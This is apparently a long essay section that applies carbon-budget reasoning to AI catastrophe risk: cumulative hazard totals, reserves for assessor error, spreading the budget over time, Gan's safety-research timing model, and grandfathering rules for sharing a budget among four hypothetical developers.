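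How much to spend also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years, and half of that risk is avoidable. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part. Counting only the interests of people already alive, he finds it best to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years. Halving the starting risk to 0.5% lowers the answer to 8.3%. Spending at least 1% is worthwhile under most of the assumptions he tried, and the exceptions combine a low risk with spending that does little to reduce it. Stanford GSB, where Jones teaches, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year (2026).

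Jones uses his formula to work out how much to spend, but it also implies a total for the risk. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 1.58 years of GDP in all, would remove about two-thirds of the avoidable half of the risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction. That is a cumulative hazard of 0.0067 over ten years, compared with 0.105 over five years in the invented example. A government could adopt this total as its budget, on the grounds that reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth.

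That total is small mainly because Jones starts from a cautiously low risk of 1%. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10%, depending on the question. AI Futures Project uses 75%, far outside the range Jones considered. If the starting risk were that high and half of it were still unavoidable, no amount of spending could bring it below 37.5%. The share of the risk that spending can remove therefore matters at least as much as the value of a life, and nobody has measured it for AI.

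The expected benefits of AI can also raise the total. In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because the people taking them would live longer if extinction were avoided. Two governments that agreed on the dangers could still set very different totals if they expected different benefits.

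Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) doubt that anyone can yet properly weigh the benefits of AI against its risks. Their memo, *Risk Tiers*, reports on a meeting at Oxford of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. They write that the benefits are spread thinly and hard to predict, and that it is unclear how to weigh a gain in GDP against lives lost to a terrorist attack. They are firmer that governments should choose the total after public deliberation, perhaps helped by surveys of the people affected or by evidence of the risks that people already accept.

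They also point out that "society is accepting risk from all companies collectively", while most discussion is about what each company does on its own. That is the strongest reason to set the total before dividing it among companies.

### No conversion factor

Climate scientists can convert a temperature limit into tonnes of CO2 because warming per tonne is a physical quantity, which they have estimated from long records and models. The 0.45°C figure is uncertain, but a government can use it to estimate how many power stations and cars fit under the limit. The formula H = −ln(1 − P) only converts a probability into units that can be added, and it applies equally to plane crashes and house fires. No physical law determines how much hazard comes from a training run of a given size, or from a month of letting AI systems do research.

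Setting the total for AI is therefore the easy part. The 0.105 follows from the 10% by definition, so nobody will ever have to revise it. All the uncertainty is in how much of the total each developer has used, which independent assessors have to judge. With CO2, by contrast, engineers can count the tonnes fairly well, but scientists disagree about the total.

Suppose the four developers have used 0.053 of a budget of about 0.105 by month 30, and the assessors then discover that they have been underestimating every model's risk by half. The developers have actually used the whole budget, with thirty months left. Geden's worry applies with more force here than to carbon budgets, because if the assessors later halved their estimates, the developers would gain extra budget that looked like a reward for good behaviour.

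Nuclear and aviation regulators also have no law of nature to rely on, but they can combine failure records for pumps, valves and engines into an estimate for the whole machine. Nobody has records of past losses of control over AI. Caputo and colleagues recommend numerical estimates wherever the evidence supports them, as it may for cyberattacks, where small incidents come before large ones. They expect error bars too wide to be useful for other risks, and give loss of control as an example of a harm whose severity is hard to estimate.

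### A reserve for error

Governments can allow for bad estimates by sharing out less than the total. The carbon budget for an 83% chance does this by holding back 100 of the 130 billion tonnes in case the climate responds more strongly than expected. Caputo and colleagues propose safety buffers for AI on the same principle. The buffers would be larger when measurements are less accurate or risks are more severe, and shrinking them would require stronger evidence for more severe risks.

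In the invented example, holding back a fifth of the budget would leave 0.084 to share and reduce A's half from 0.053 to 0.042. The chance of catastrophe would then stay within 10% as long as the assessors' estimates were no more than a fifth too low. If the true hazard were double the estimate, the total would be 0.168, a 15% chance of catastrophe. Covering that error would mean holding back half the budget. If the estimates turned out to be right, the developers would have run only a 5% risk, but they would have given up whatever the other half would have let them build.

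When assessors report an average over everything they consider possible, that figure already includes their own uncertainty, so the reserve shouldn't count it again. The reserve is for what the average leaves out, such as a kind of failure that no assessor thought of, or companies persuading assessors that their models are safe, a pressure that AI Futures Project expects. These errors probably run in the same direction for all four developers, so they won't cancel out when the assessors add up the shares.

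Governments that want to match the carbon budget's 83% need to estimate an error factor that the assessors have only a one-in-six chance of exceeding. If that factor is four, governments can share out 0.026, a quarter of the total, which happens to be close to the fraction that the carbon budget leaves. Better measurement would let them release more. But some errors are too large for any reserve. In the earlier example of A's three checkers with a shared blind spot, the assessor's estimate was a hundred times too low, and covering an error that large would leave about 0.001 for all four developers.

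## Spreading the total over time

A total risk budget doesn't set how much of it developers may use in any one year. Carbon budgets leave the same question open. To have an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, the world can emit only 130 billion more tonnes of CO2, but any series of yearly emissions that adds up to that total fits the budget.

### Net zero and overshoot

Yearly amounts that continue forever can add up to a finite total only if they shrink towards zero. For CO2, the end point is net zero, when people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit. Until then, emissions keep using up the budget, however slowly.

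At the present rate, Climate Change Tracker expects the budget to run out in 2029, and emissions would then have to stop at once. If emissions instead fell in a straight line from the start of 2026, they would have to reach zero in 6.2 years, early in 2032. If the decline started a year later, they would have to reach zero in only 4.2 years, early in 2031. Each year of delay therefore shortens the time available for cutting by two years. Emissions could also fall by about 28% every year, which would keep their total within 130 billion tonnes even though they would never quite reach zero.

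Emitting more than the carbon budget is called overshoot, and it can be reversed only by removing CO2 from the air. An overshoot of 100 billion tonnes would add about 0.045°C of warming. Reversing it would require removing roughly 100 billion tonnes, more than two years of emissions at the present rate.

The final temperature hardly depends on which of these paths the world takes, but the choice matters a great deal to the people who have to make the cuts, because each tonne that one group emits early leaves one less for a later group to emit.

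### A budget divided between generations

In 2021, Germany's highest court ruled on a case about spreading emissions cuts over time. The country's 2019 Federal Climate Change Act required greenhouse gas emissions to be at least 55% lower in 2030 than in 1990 and set yearly limits for each sector of the economy. It set none for the years after 2030, and only required the government to set them in 2025. Several groups filed constitutional complaints, including German children and people living in Bangladesh and Nepal.

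The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021* (2021) cites a calculation by the German Advisory Council on the Environment, an expert panel, that Germany could emit another 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020. That figure assumed a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.75°C and gave Germany a share in proportion to its population. The judges compared it with the Act's limits up to 2030, which added up to about 7 billion tonnes of all greenhouse gases, of which more than 6 billion would be CO2. That would leave less than 1 billion tonnes for all the years after 2030, barely enough for one more year at the emissions expected by then. The limits also left out land use and Germany's part of international aviation and shipping.

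The judges nevertheless let the 2030 limits stand. The national budget was based on the IPCC's global estimates of 420 billion tonnes for 1.5°C and 1,170 billion for 2°C, and uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds could move these by 400 billion tonnes in either direction. The judges therefore declined to use the national budget as an exact legal benchmark, but they did not let parliament ignore it, since the true budget could as easily be smaller as larger. They held that where damage may be irreversible, lawmakers must consider even indications of it, provided these are reliable enough.

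The court found the Act unconstitutional because it had no adequate plan for the years after 2030. *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), the court's summary for the public, explains that one generation may not use up large parts of the budget while doing little to reduce emissions if this leaves the next with drastic cuts and a general loss of freedom. Almost everything people do still causes emissions, and most CO2 stays in the air, so a generous limit for 2025 restricts what people may do in 2035. The court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to settle how the limits would tighten after 2030. The rules had to come early enough, and reach far enough ahead, for people to plan by them. Parliament also had to set the yearly amounts itself or give the government detailed instructions for setting them.

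In *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity*, the legal scholar Buser calls the operative part of the decision "rather limited" and attributes this to the uncertainty about Germany's budget. The campaign group Germanwatch reads the ruling as steering politicians towards budgets without requiring them to use one. A reformed Act came before the German parliament in June 2021, well ahead of the deadline.

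An AI risk budget could have the same fault as the German Act. Suppose the four developers use 0.095 of their 0.105 in the first two years. That leaves 0.010 for the remaining three years, or less than 0.03% a month. If D has published the model from the earlier example, that model alone adds 0.05% a month, so the group would exceed the budget even if everyone stopped all research. A five-year budget that sets no limit for the sixth year leaves a similar problem to whoever governs then.

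The ruling also suggests how to handle an uncertain total. The judges thought the German carbon budget too uncertain to enforce to the tonne, but they still required a schedule. Governments could likewise require each developer to publish well in advance how its use of the risk budget will fall, and revise the amounts as assessors' estimates of hazard improve.

### A ceiling without an end date

The AI Futures Project suggests that each company keep its risk of causing a catastrophe below 1% a month, but sets no end date for this rule. If three companies stay at the limit for eighteen months, their cumulative hazard is 0.54, which is a 42% chance of catastrophe. That is close to the 40% from which the group derived the rule, because it had eighteen months in mind. After five years at the limit, the cumulative hazard is 1.80 and the chance of catastrophe is 83%. After ten years, the chance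 is 97%.

The actual monthly maximum might be higher than 1%. The group expects the early months to be less dangerous than the later ones, so it would set the maximum above the average. Companies that used the full maximum from the start would then exceed 40% within the eighteen months.

A total without a ceiling has the opposite weakness, because the four developers could use the whole 0.105 in a single month and stay within their budget. The chance of catastrophe would still be 10%, but assessors would have no time to find out whether they had underestimated it. Governments can set both limits. With a total of 0.105 and a ceiling of 0.5% a month for all four together, the budget lasts at least 21 months, which gives assessors that long to correct their estimates.

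### A budget for all time

Toby Ord's example of a risk that shrinks every century showed that a permanent budget can hold only if the hazard keeps falling. Even at a constant 0.01% a month, about a twentieth of the average rate the hypothetical budget allows, the developers would use up 0.105 in under 88 years. If the hazard is instead 5% in the first year and halves every year after that, the yearly amounts (0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on) never add up to more than 0.10. That total corresponds to a 9.5% chance of catastrophe over all future time.

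The hazard also has to fall fast enough. If it started at 5% and fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of that in the following years, the total would pass 0.105 in the fifth year and keep growing without limit. When the hazard falls by the same fraction each year, the total is the first year's hazard divided by that fraction. A permanent budget of 0.105 therefore requires a yearly fall of 48% if the first year's hazard is 5%, and 19% if it is 2%. If the four developers' combined hazard is 1% a month in the first year, they use 0.12 and exceed the permanent budget before the hazard starts to fall.

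A permanent budget requires what Ord calls existential security, which he describes in *The Precipice* as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To reach it, people first have to get through the immediate dangers and then build safeguards that keep the risk falling. He doesn't ask for zero risk, which he considers impossible. Even a constant risk can be acceptable if it is small enough and the future has an end. One chance in 100 trillion a year adds up to about 1% over a trillion years.

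A risk budget can hold permanently only if the world reaches existential security, just as a carbon budget can hold permanently only if emissions reach net zero. Ord gives two reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever-increasing effort. Some work, such as building institutions to manage the risk, protects every later period as well as the present one. There may also be a limited number of dangerous technologies left to invent. Neither reason guarantees a fall of 48% a year, and a government that can't count on such a fall should treat a five-year budget as the first part of a longer one.

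### Learning first and developing later

How quickly the hazard can fall depends on safety research. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built the most detailed model of how to time that research. The model appears in a single-author preprint, and its numbers are judgments about a scenario, mostly the AI Futures Project's, not measurements.

The model covers the period from fully automated coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes eighteen months. The developer's computing power doubles every six months, and at full speed it puts 50% of that power into making its AI more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. Progress accelerates because computing power grows and better AI speeds up the research that produces its successors. The developer covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

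At any moment the hazard is

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard per unit of progress × speed of progress) × exp(−S)

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Because step hazard comes with each advance in capability, doubling the speed of progress doubles it per month but leaves the sum for the whole climb unchanged. At the 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Putting all computing power into safety, twenty times as much, speeds up learning only 2.7 times.

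If safety research achieved nothing, slowing development steadily would only add months of state hazard. Gan calculates that, in that case, using fixed limits on computing power to hold development back for a year would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, from 75% to about 80%.

Gan's regulator promises to cap the combined risk from three companies at 4.9% a month, or about 1.6% each. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than twelve months later than it would at full speed. AI Futures Project thinks China would need twelve months to catch up.

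The ceiling determines how much safety knowledge the developer needs by the end. Without any protection, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. (A hazard is a rate, so it can exceed 1.) This hazard is 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve it nearly six times. With all computing power on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the full reduction takes 17.2 months. The developer has thirty months, the original eighteen plus the permitted twelve. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep both promises.

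Gan proposes that the developer put all its computing power into safety research for twelve months, without advancing its AI. The developer then follows the full-speed path, reaching every level of capability exactly twelve months late, which keeps the delay within the limit. Its computing power has quadrupled during the wait, so the capability research that would have taken 50% of it now takes 12.5%, and the other 87.5% can go to safety. The policy keeps the hazard under the ceiling as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. It leaves no computing power for serving customers during the full thirty months.

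Gan measures cost as the share of AI services' value that customers lose over five years. The table gives results for the full policy and for a cheaper version, which begins with 7.5 months of learning and then leaves 39% of computing power for customers.

| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None |
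| Learn for 12 months, then replay | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | 13% |
| Learn for 12 months, then replay | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then replay with customers | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

The 8% in the second row corresponds to a cumulative hazard of about 0.08, which would fit within the invented budget of 0.105. The comparison with 75% understates the improvement, since full speed would be more dangerous than that if safety research were weaker. Over the first two years, however, customers lose all of the benefit under the full policy and about half under the lighter one.

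Staying at the hazard ceiling of 4.9% a month for thirty months would give a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than the 75% at full speed. The policy's total risk is far lower because its hazard is near the ceiling only at the very end. Gan notes that a cumulative budget would limit the probability directly.

A ceiling can also increase the total risk. In one test, Gan made safety research a quarter as productive and adjusted the underlying hazards so that developing at full speed still carried a 75% chance of catastrophe. A developer that slowed down as much as the ceiling required fell up to 52 months behind, and the chance of catastrophe rose to 95% because the lower hazard lasted much longer. Without the hazard adjustment, the ceiling still raised the chance, but by less than one percentage point.

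### How far to trust the 8%

The productivity of safety research is the model's most important input, and Gan had to infer it. AI Futures Project expects regulation to produce a drop from 75% to about 40%. Gan assumed this drop would come from a twelve-month pause at the start, and calculated how productive safety research must be for the pause to achieve it. The 8% therefore depends on a guess about a regulation that nobody has tried. Gan acknowledges that the magnitudes are judgments, and recommends measuring how much safety research reduces hazard before promising anything.

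Other inputs matter less, or affect only how much service customers lose. Lowering the starting risk to 25%, 10% or 5%, and the ceiling to match, doesn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds. If the climb takes 36 months at full speed, the learn-first policy still leaves about a 7% risk, but customers lose 43% of five-year services because they wait until month 48.

Gan also assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any rule. This is hard to believe for a company that has no customers for two and a half years, since customers help pay for the chips. If growth slowed, the replay would need a larger share of computing power and leave less for safety. Gan assumes that developers obey the rule, leaves racing between them to other work, and counts hazard only until the climb ends, though a five-year budget would also have to cover the months after that.

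AI Futures Project and Gan disagree about when delay helps most. AI Futures Project argues that slowing down matters most late, when the danger is greater and more capable models can help with safety work. Gan compares twelve-month pauses that start at different times and shift capability research into safety. In the main case, starting immediately is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%, because what researchers learn early reduces the risk at every later step. This holds even if safety research triples in productivity as models improve. The best start date moves substantially only if, on top of that, half of what researchers learn about early models stops applying to later ones. Pausing at month 9 is then best, and leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

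In that last case the two views are closer than they look, since Gan's best pause also comes midway. But a developer going at full speed passes Gan's hazard ceiling in month 13, and pausing after that can't undo the violation. The timing of any AI risk budget depends on whether knowledge about today's models will still protect people from much stronger ones, which is an empirical question.

### Using the budget early, late or evenly

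Governments can let developers use most of the budget early, spread it evenly, or save most of it for the end. For CO2, all three choices lead to nearly the same warming, but they affect who has to make the cuts, which was the German judges' concern. For AI, the choice can also affect how much progress developers can make for the same total risk.

Suppose one advance in capability would use 0.05 of the budget if developers made it in the first year, and safety research halves that figure every year. The amount of progress that fits within the invented budget of 0.105 then depends heavily on when developers make it.

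| When developers use the 0.105 | Advances if safety research halves the hazard every year | Advances if safety research does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| All in the first year | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Evenly, 0.021 a year | 13 | 2.1 |
| All in the fifth year | 34 | 2.1 |

The chance of catastrophe over the five years is 10% in every cell. In the right-hand column, timing makes no difference, as with CO2. The advantage of waiting comes entirely from progress in safety research, so a government that expects little progress has little reason to delay for it.

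The middle column leaves out two things that count against waiting. Models already in use add state hazard while developers wait. If these models added 0.021 a year and safety research couldn't reduce it, which is plausible for published weights, they would use the whole budget by the end of the fifth year and leave nothing for any advance. The table also assumes that researchers learn just as fast without new models. If they need stronger models to study, as AI Futures Project expects, then using some of the budget early lets later advances use less of it, and saving everything for the fifth year would be a mistake.

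Uncertainty in the hazard estimates is a reason to delay using the budget. Suppose assessors discover after two years that every hazard was twice their estimate. Under the even schedule, developers have used 0.084 instead of 0.042 and can still keep the total within 0.105. If they had used the whole budget in the first year, according to the original estimates, they would actually have used 0.21, a 19% chance of catastrophe, and the discovery would have come too late to reduce it.

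Saving an AI risk budget for later is politically awkward in a different way from cutting CO2. It restrains developers now and leaves later governments with a large budget and pressure to use it at once, whereas postponing climate action lets people emit now and leaves the effort to later governments. The saved budget is worth more only if safety research has progressed in the meantime, so assessors should check this before releasing it. The rules on trading should determine whether a single developer may save its own unused permits.

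### Whether safety research can repay an overspend

If the world overshoots its carbon budget, removing CO2 can bring the temperature back down, at least roughly. Safety research is the obvious counterpart in AI, but it can do only part of what CO2 removal does.

A cumulative budget lets developers make up for a bad year. Suppose the four developers use 0.06 in the first year instead of the planned 0.021. They have 0.045 left for the next four years, and if safety research makes later models safer, they may be able to stay within that without giving up much. If they do, the five-year total is still at most 0.105, and the chance of catastrophe measured from the start is still at most 10%.

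Later research can't make up for an overspent total. If the developers use 0.16 in the first two years, they have run a 15% chance of catastrophe. If nothing happens and they then switch off every model for good, the people of year three are safe, but the developers have still exceeded the 10% limit that governments promised at the start. No later discovery can reduce a risk already taken. Gan similarly argues that later research can't erase an earlier violation of a monthly ceiling. Removing a tonne of CO2, by contrast, prevents the further warming it would have caused.

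A published model is different, because part of its hazard is still to come. D's model adds 0.03 over five years, and after two years 0.012 of that is in the past. If researchers then found a way to halve the danger from the model, for example by strengthening the systems it could attack, they would remove 0.009 of the remaining 0.018. Governments could return that 0.009 to the budget, but the 0.012 would still count against it.

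Governments shouldn't give developers separate credits for safety research. Safer models already use less of the budget, so a credit would count the same reduction twice. Credits for research that hasn't happened yet would be even riskier. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the country could enlarge its carbon budget by removing CO2 and concluded that nobody could predict how well this would work on a large scale. If developers used an extra 0.039 in the first year because they expected safety research to succeed, and it failed, they would have to make up the difference by running fewer models and making fewer advances.

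## Sharing by present use (grandfathering)

A schedule limits the total hazard that developers may add each year, but it doesn't set A's share or D's. The simplest rule for setting shares is grandfathering, which lets each party keep the share it already uses. Kamminga (2020), in *The Intrinsic Justifiability of Grandfathering in Climate Politics*, describes grandfathering as arguably the principle that politicians use most and philosophers oppose most.

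### The formula and its uses

The formula is

share = own emissions ÷ total emissions

and each party receives that share of the budget. Kulionis, Froemelt and Pfister (2021), in *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water*, applied it to Switzerland's part of several global environmental limits. They trace it to the idea of "acquired rights", under which using a common resource gives a country a claim to go on using it. They like the rule because it is simple, the data exist, and it partly allows for local conditions, such as a dry region's greater need for water. It also gives the same answer whether governments divide a budget directly among companies or first among countries, as long as they use the same measure throughout.

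The European Union openly used grandfathering when it started its carbon market, at first giving existing emitters nearly all their permits free. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set most rich countries' limits at 92% of their 1990 emissions, though Australia got 108% and Iceland 110% (Knight 2012, *What is grandfathering?*).

Grandfathering also enters schemes whose designers never mention it. If every party has to cut by the same percentage, the shares stay as they were. A pathway that starts each country at its current emissions has a similar effect. Under Contraction and Convergence, a plan from the Global Commons Institute, national shares move in a straight line from present emissions to equal amounts per person by an agreed date. But shares largely follow the old pattern in the early years, when the world still emits the most. If world emissions also fell in a straight line and reached zero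 on the agreed date, a country that started above its equal per-person share would keep two-thirds of that excess in its share of the whole budget. China, with a third of fossil CO2 and a sixth of the world's people, would receive about 28% of the budget.

In 2009 someone leaked a draft agreement that Denmark and other rich countries had prepared for the Copenhagen climate summit. It would have halved world emissions by 2050 and cut those of rich countries by 80%. According to *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (Bovens, 2011), developing countries were outraged because they calculated that people in rich countries would still emit about twice as much each as people in poorer ones.

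An AI regulator could make the same choice without noticing. To make the budget last five years, the four developers together have to cut their hazard by 82%. The obvious instruction is for each to cut its own hazard by 82%, which is grandfathering. A freeze on new training runs has a similar effect, because it leaves each developer with the capabilities it has already reached.

### The case for it

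The most practical argument for grandfathering is that large emitters won't sign anything else. Bovens compares this to making concessions to the Mafia, which may prevent a bloodbath but doesn't make the terms fair. The argument gives the other parties a reason to accept a grandfathered deal, but it doesn't justify insisting on one.

People in rich countries have also built their lives around high emissions, for instance by living where they can't get to work without a car. A sudden cut would upset plans they made in good faith. But cuts in rich countries mostly reduce luxuries, while cuts in poor countries can reduce necessities, so this argument can't justify today's shares.

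Knight defends only a "moderate" version of grandfathering, which treats past emissions as one reason among several for a larger share, and stronger reasons may outweigh it. This version falls between strong grandfathering, in which only past emissions count, and weak grandfathering, in which they merely break ties. Suppose two equally rich people emit 6 tonnes and 3 tonnes, and together must come down to 5. If each gets 2 tonnes, one tonne is left. Without it, the first person has to cut by two-thirds and the second by only a third, so the first probably needs it more.

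*Moderate Emissions Grandfathering* (Knight, 2013) applies the same reasoning to Australia, which emitted about 18 tonnes per person, and Germany, which emitted about 9. A limit of 6 tonnes per person would mean a 67% cut for Australians and a 33% cut for Germans. Knight suggests 8 tonnes for Australians and 4 for Germans instead. He thinks poor countries' needs come first, so his argument mainly affects how rich countries share what remains.

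The philosopher Rudolf Schuessler, as summarised by Kamminga, reaches a similar result by treating the discovery of global warming as bad luck for industrial countries. They learned of it around 1990, when they already depended on fossil fuels, so he argues that justice allows them time to adjust. His argument supports a larger share only until they have adjusted.

Some evidence suggests that grandfathering keeps costs down. Pedersen, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *30.000 ways to reach 55% decarbonization of the European electricity sector*, modelled the power systems of 33 countries in 2030 and compared several rules for setting national emissions limits. Grandfathering came relatively close to the lowest possible cost for the emissions cut it achieved, while sharing by population was further away. But a rule that gave richer countries less also did well, so low cost isn't unique to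 grandfathering.

Bovens goes further, arguing that past use can itself create a right. He starts from John Locke's theory that people may claim unowned land by working it, provided they leave enough and as good for others and waste nothing. The first steam engines harmed nobody, so on this view their owners acquired a claim to part of the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. Once emissions became harmful, nobody could acquire new claims. Bovens compares this to a lake where people have gradually launched boats. Few people would object if, once the lake became crowded, the authorities licensed the boats already there and made newcomers buy a licence from an existing owner.

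### The case against it

Simon Caney, a philosopher who has written widely on climate justice, has two objections to grandfathering, and most ethicists who write on the subject agree with him. Grandfathering would lock poor countries into poverty, because they would receive few emission rights when they need to develop. It also, in the words that Kamminga quotes, "remunerates people for behavior that has caused the problem".

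Knight answers the first objection by putting basic needs ahead of past emissions. He answers the second by denying that a larger share is a reward. If someone needs 6 tonnes to live as well as a neighbour does on 4, receiving 6 does not make them better off than the neighbour. It may even be right to let people gradually wind down an activity they should never have started.

Bovens also rejects much of what his argument first seems to justify. Fixing the emission rights of an Indian and an American at a ratio of 1 to 100 would, he writes, be "bordering on moral madness". A person who can't get a boat licence can find another hobby, but a country that can't industrialise stays poor. He would also make rich countries compensate for what they emitted after emissions became harmful. Under his proposal, emission rights start unequal and gradually become equal.

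Knight rejects the Lockean starting point, which is a right to claim unowned resources. This right appeals to people because everyone has it equally, but later generations find nothing left to claim. Kamminga tries to avoid this problem by arguing that coal and oil became resources only because some societies worked out how to use them, which gives those societies a claim to continue using them. That may support a claim to the fuel, but it doesn't explain why other people should accept the warming from burning it.

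The two sides also disagree about whether ignorance is an excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* sets out the argument that early emitters can't be liable for harm they could not have foreseen. One reply is that nobody has had this excuse for several decades. The philosopher Axel Gosseries holds that the excuse ended in 1995 for emissions, and denies compensation to people who should have seen that the old arrangement was "obviously illegitimate". Knight replies that ordinary citizens don't choose their country's emissions and can't easily see the harm, so it would be unfair to make them bear the whole cost of the change.

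### The four developers' shares

Under a budget of 0.105, grandfathering by hazard gives these results. (The shares add up to 0.106 because of rounding.)

| Developer | Present hazard per month | Share of budget over five years | Average hazard allowed per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50% | 0.053 | 0.088% |
| B | 0.30% | 0.032 | 0.053% |
| C | 0.15% | 0.016 | 0.026% |
| D | 0.05% | 0.005 | 0.009% |

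All four have to cut by the same 82%, but the cuts aren't equally hard. Suppose A and B once had equally capable models and each caused a hazard of 0.5% a month, until B paid for safeguards that reduced its own to 0.3%. Without them, B would now get 42% of the budget, or 0.044. The safeguards reduced its share by more than a quarter, and part of what it lost went to A.

B also has to find its next 82% reduction after using up the easiest measures, while A can start by copying B's. Knight makes the same point about countries, where higher emitters usually have more "low hanging fruit", and concludes that their shares should rise less than in proportion to their emissions. Proportional shares therefore give A more than even a philosopher sympathetic to grandfathering would. The problem is worse for hazard than for CO2, because a country with high emissions usually gets extra electricity or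 steel in return, whereas a developer can double its hazard by skipping tests.

### Hazard, computing power or capability

Governments could avoid rewarding carelessness by basing shares on something other than hazard. The literature on AI risk budgets has barely discussed this choice. In one example from *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, a company that has deployed 20% of AI computing power gets 20% of the risk budget. The paper warns that this favours incumbents.

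Suppose B has 50% of the four developers' computing power and A has 30%, with C and D at 15% and 5% as before. B now gets 0.053 and A gets 0.032. B has to cut its hazard by 71% and A by 89%, so B, the more careful of the two, has the easier task. Computing power is also easier to check than hazard.

Computing power is still a crude measure of what a developer needs. A company that trains good models efficiently would get a smaller hazard allowance than one that wastes its chips. Another company might use most of its computing power to answer customers' questions with an old model that adds little risk, yet receive a large allowance that it could use for something more dangerous.

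Test scores don't divide meaningfully into shares, although capability looks closer to what people value. Suppose the four developers' best models score 160, 155, 150 and 140 on some index. Dividing each score by the total gives A 26% and D 23%. If the index had started 130 points lower, the same models would score 30, 25, 20 and 10, and A would get 35% and D 12%. Because a capability index has no true zero, unlike emissions measured in tonnes of CO2, the shares would depend on where its designer chose to start the scale.

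### The rush before the baseline date

Grandfathering needs a date or period for measuring present use. Climate agreements usually use a single year, which Knight criticises as arbitrary. A cold country that had a mild winter that year would get too small a share in every later year.

For AI, the greater danger is that developers would know the date in advance. Suppose governments announce that hazard over the coming year will determine the shares. If A doubles its hazard to 1% a month and the others do nothing, A's share rises from 50% to 67% of the budget, and D's share falls from 0.005 to 0.0035. If the other three double theirs and D does nothing, D's share falls to 0.0027. Each developer therefore gets a larger share by doubling its hazard than by leaving it unchanged, whatever the others do. If all four double, the shares don't change, but the year's hazard rises by 0.12, which is more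 than the entire five-year budget, and the chance of catastrophe in that year rises from 11% to 21%.

Developers could increase their shares by releasing models earlier and putting off safety work, even if they didn't want a more dangerous model, and both would save money. A developer could also persuade the assessors to overestimate its hazard. Once the budget began, it would want them to underestimate it, so governments should use the same method to set the shares and to measure what each developer uses.

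Publishing a model's weights would be a particularly bad way to raise a baseline. Suppose that just before the baseline date, D publishes the model from the earlier example, which adds 0.05% a month. D's measured hazard doubles, and its share rises from 5% to 9.5%. If governments then subtract the published model's hazard from the total before dividing it, D gets 0.007 instead of 0.005, while A gets 0.036 instead of 0.053. Governments can prevent this by leaving published models out of the baseline and counting their hazard against whoever published them.

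A baseline date in the past would prevent a rush to add hazard after the scheme is announced, and it is fair to ignore any hazard that developers add then. Knight accepts a related point by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, that society owes nothing extra to a person who deliberately acquires an expensive taste. But no independent assessor measured the developers' hazard in past years, so governments would have to reconstruct it from training records and old test results, or use computing power as a substitute measure. Even then, developers that expected a scheme might rush before anyone announced it.

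Averaging over several years reduces the gain but doesn't remove it. With a three-year average, A's one-year doubling would raise its share to 57% instead of 67%. But an average also lowers the share of a young company, since the years before it existed count as zero. Knight instead proposes averaging a person's emissions over the years that person has lived. For companies, this would treat a one-year-old developer fairly but let it set its whole baseline in a single year.

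### Newcomers

A fifth developer, E, that starts work after the baseline date has no past hazard, so the formula gives it no budget. D gets little more, an average of 0.009% a month, so it can't grow into a competitor of A unless its models are about ten times safer than A's at the same scale.

Bovens's lake example suggests that this may matter less for companies than for countries. The founders and investors behind E lose an opportunity, but they can put their money and talent into something else, as a person without a boat can. Customers lose more, because a fixed group of developers has less reason to cut prices or improve safety. Governments could set aside 5% of the budget for newcomers, which would lower A's share from 0.053 to 0.050. They could also require newcomers to show that their methods are safer than those of existing developers before receiving any of the reserve.

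A country without an AI developer has a stronger complaint. If advanced AI becomes as important as industry was, a rule that permanently keeps a country from developing it resembles the case in which Bovens abandons strict grandfathering.

### What carries over to young companies

The Lockean argument hardly transfers to AI. It depends on an early period in which emitters harmed nobody because the atmosphere could absorb some gas without damage. An AI risk budget has no harmless first portion, because the first unit of hazard endangers people as much as the last. Early AI models may have carried almost no hazard, but in that case their developers acquired a claim to almost no hazard. Whatever A has added since then counts against it on Bovens's theory. Kamminga's argument fits developers better than countries, since the companies did create their models. But creating a model gives a company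 a claim to sell it, not to impose a risk on everyone else.

The argument from settled expectations is also weaker for AI companies. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. In May 2023 the heads of both companies and of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so the companies can't plead ignorance about the hazard they have added since then. Knight's reply to Gosseries doesn't help them either, because it is a case for protecting citizens who have no control over their country's emissions, while a company decides how to train and release its models.

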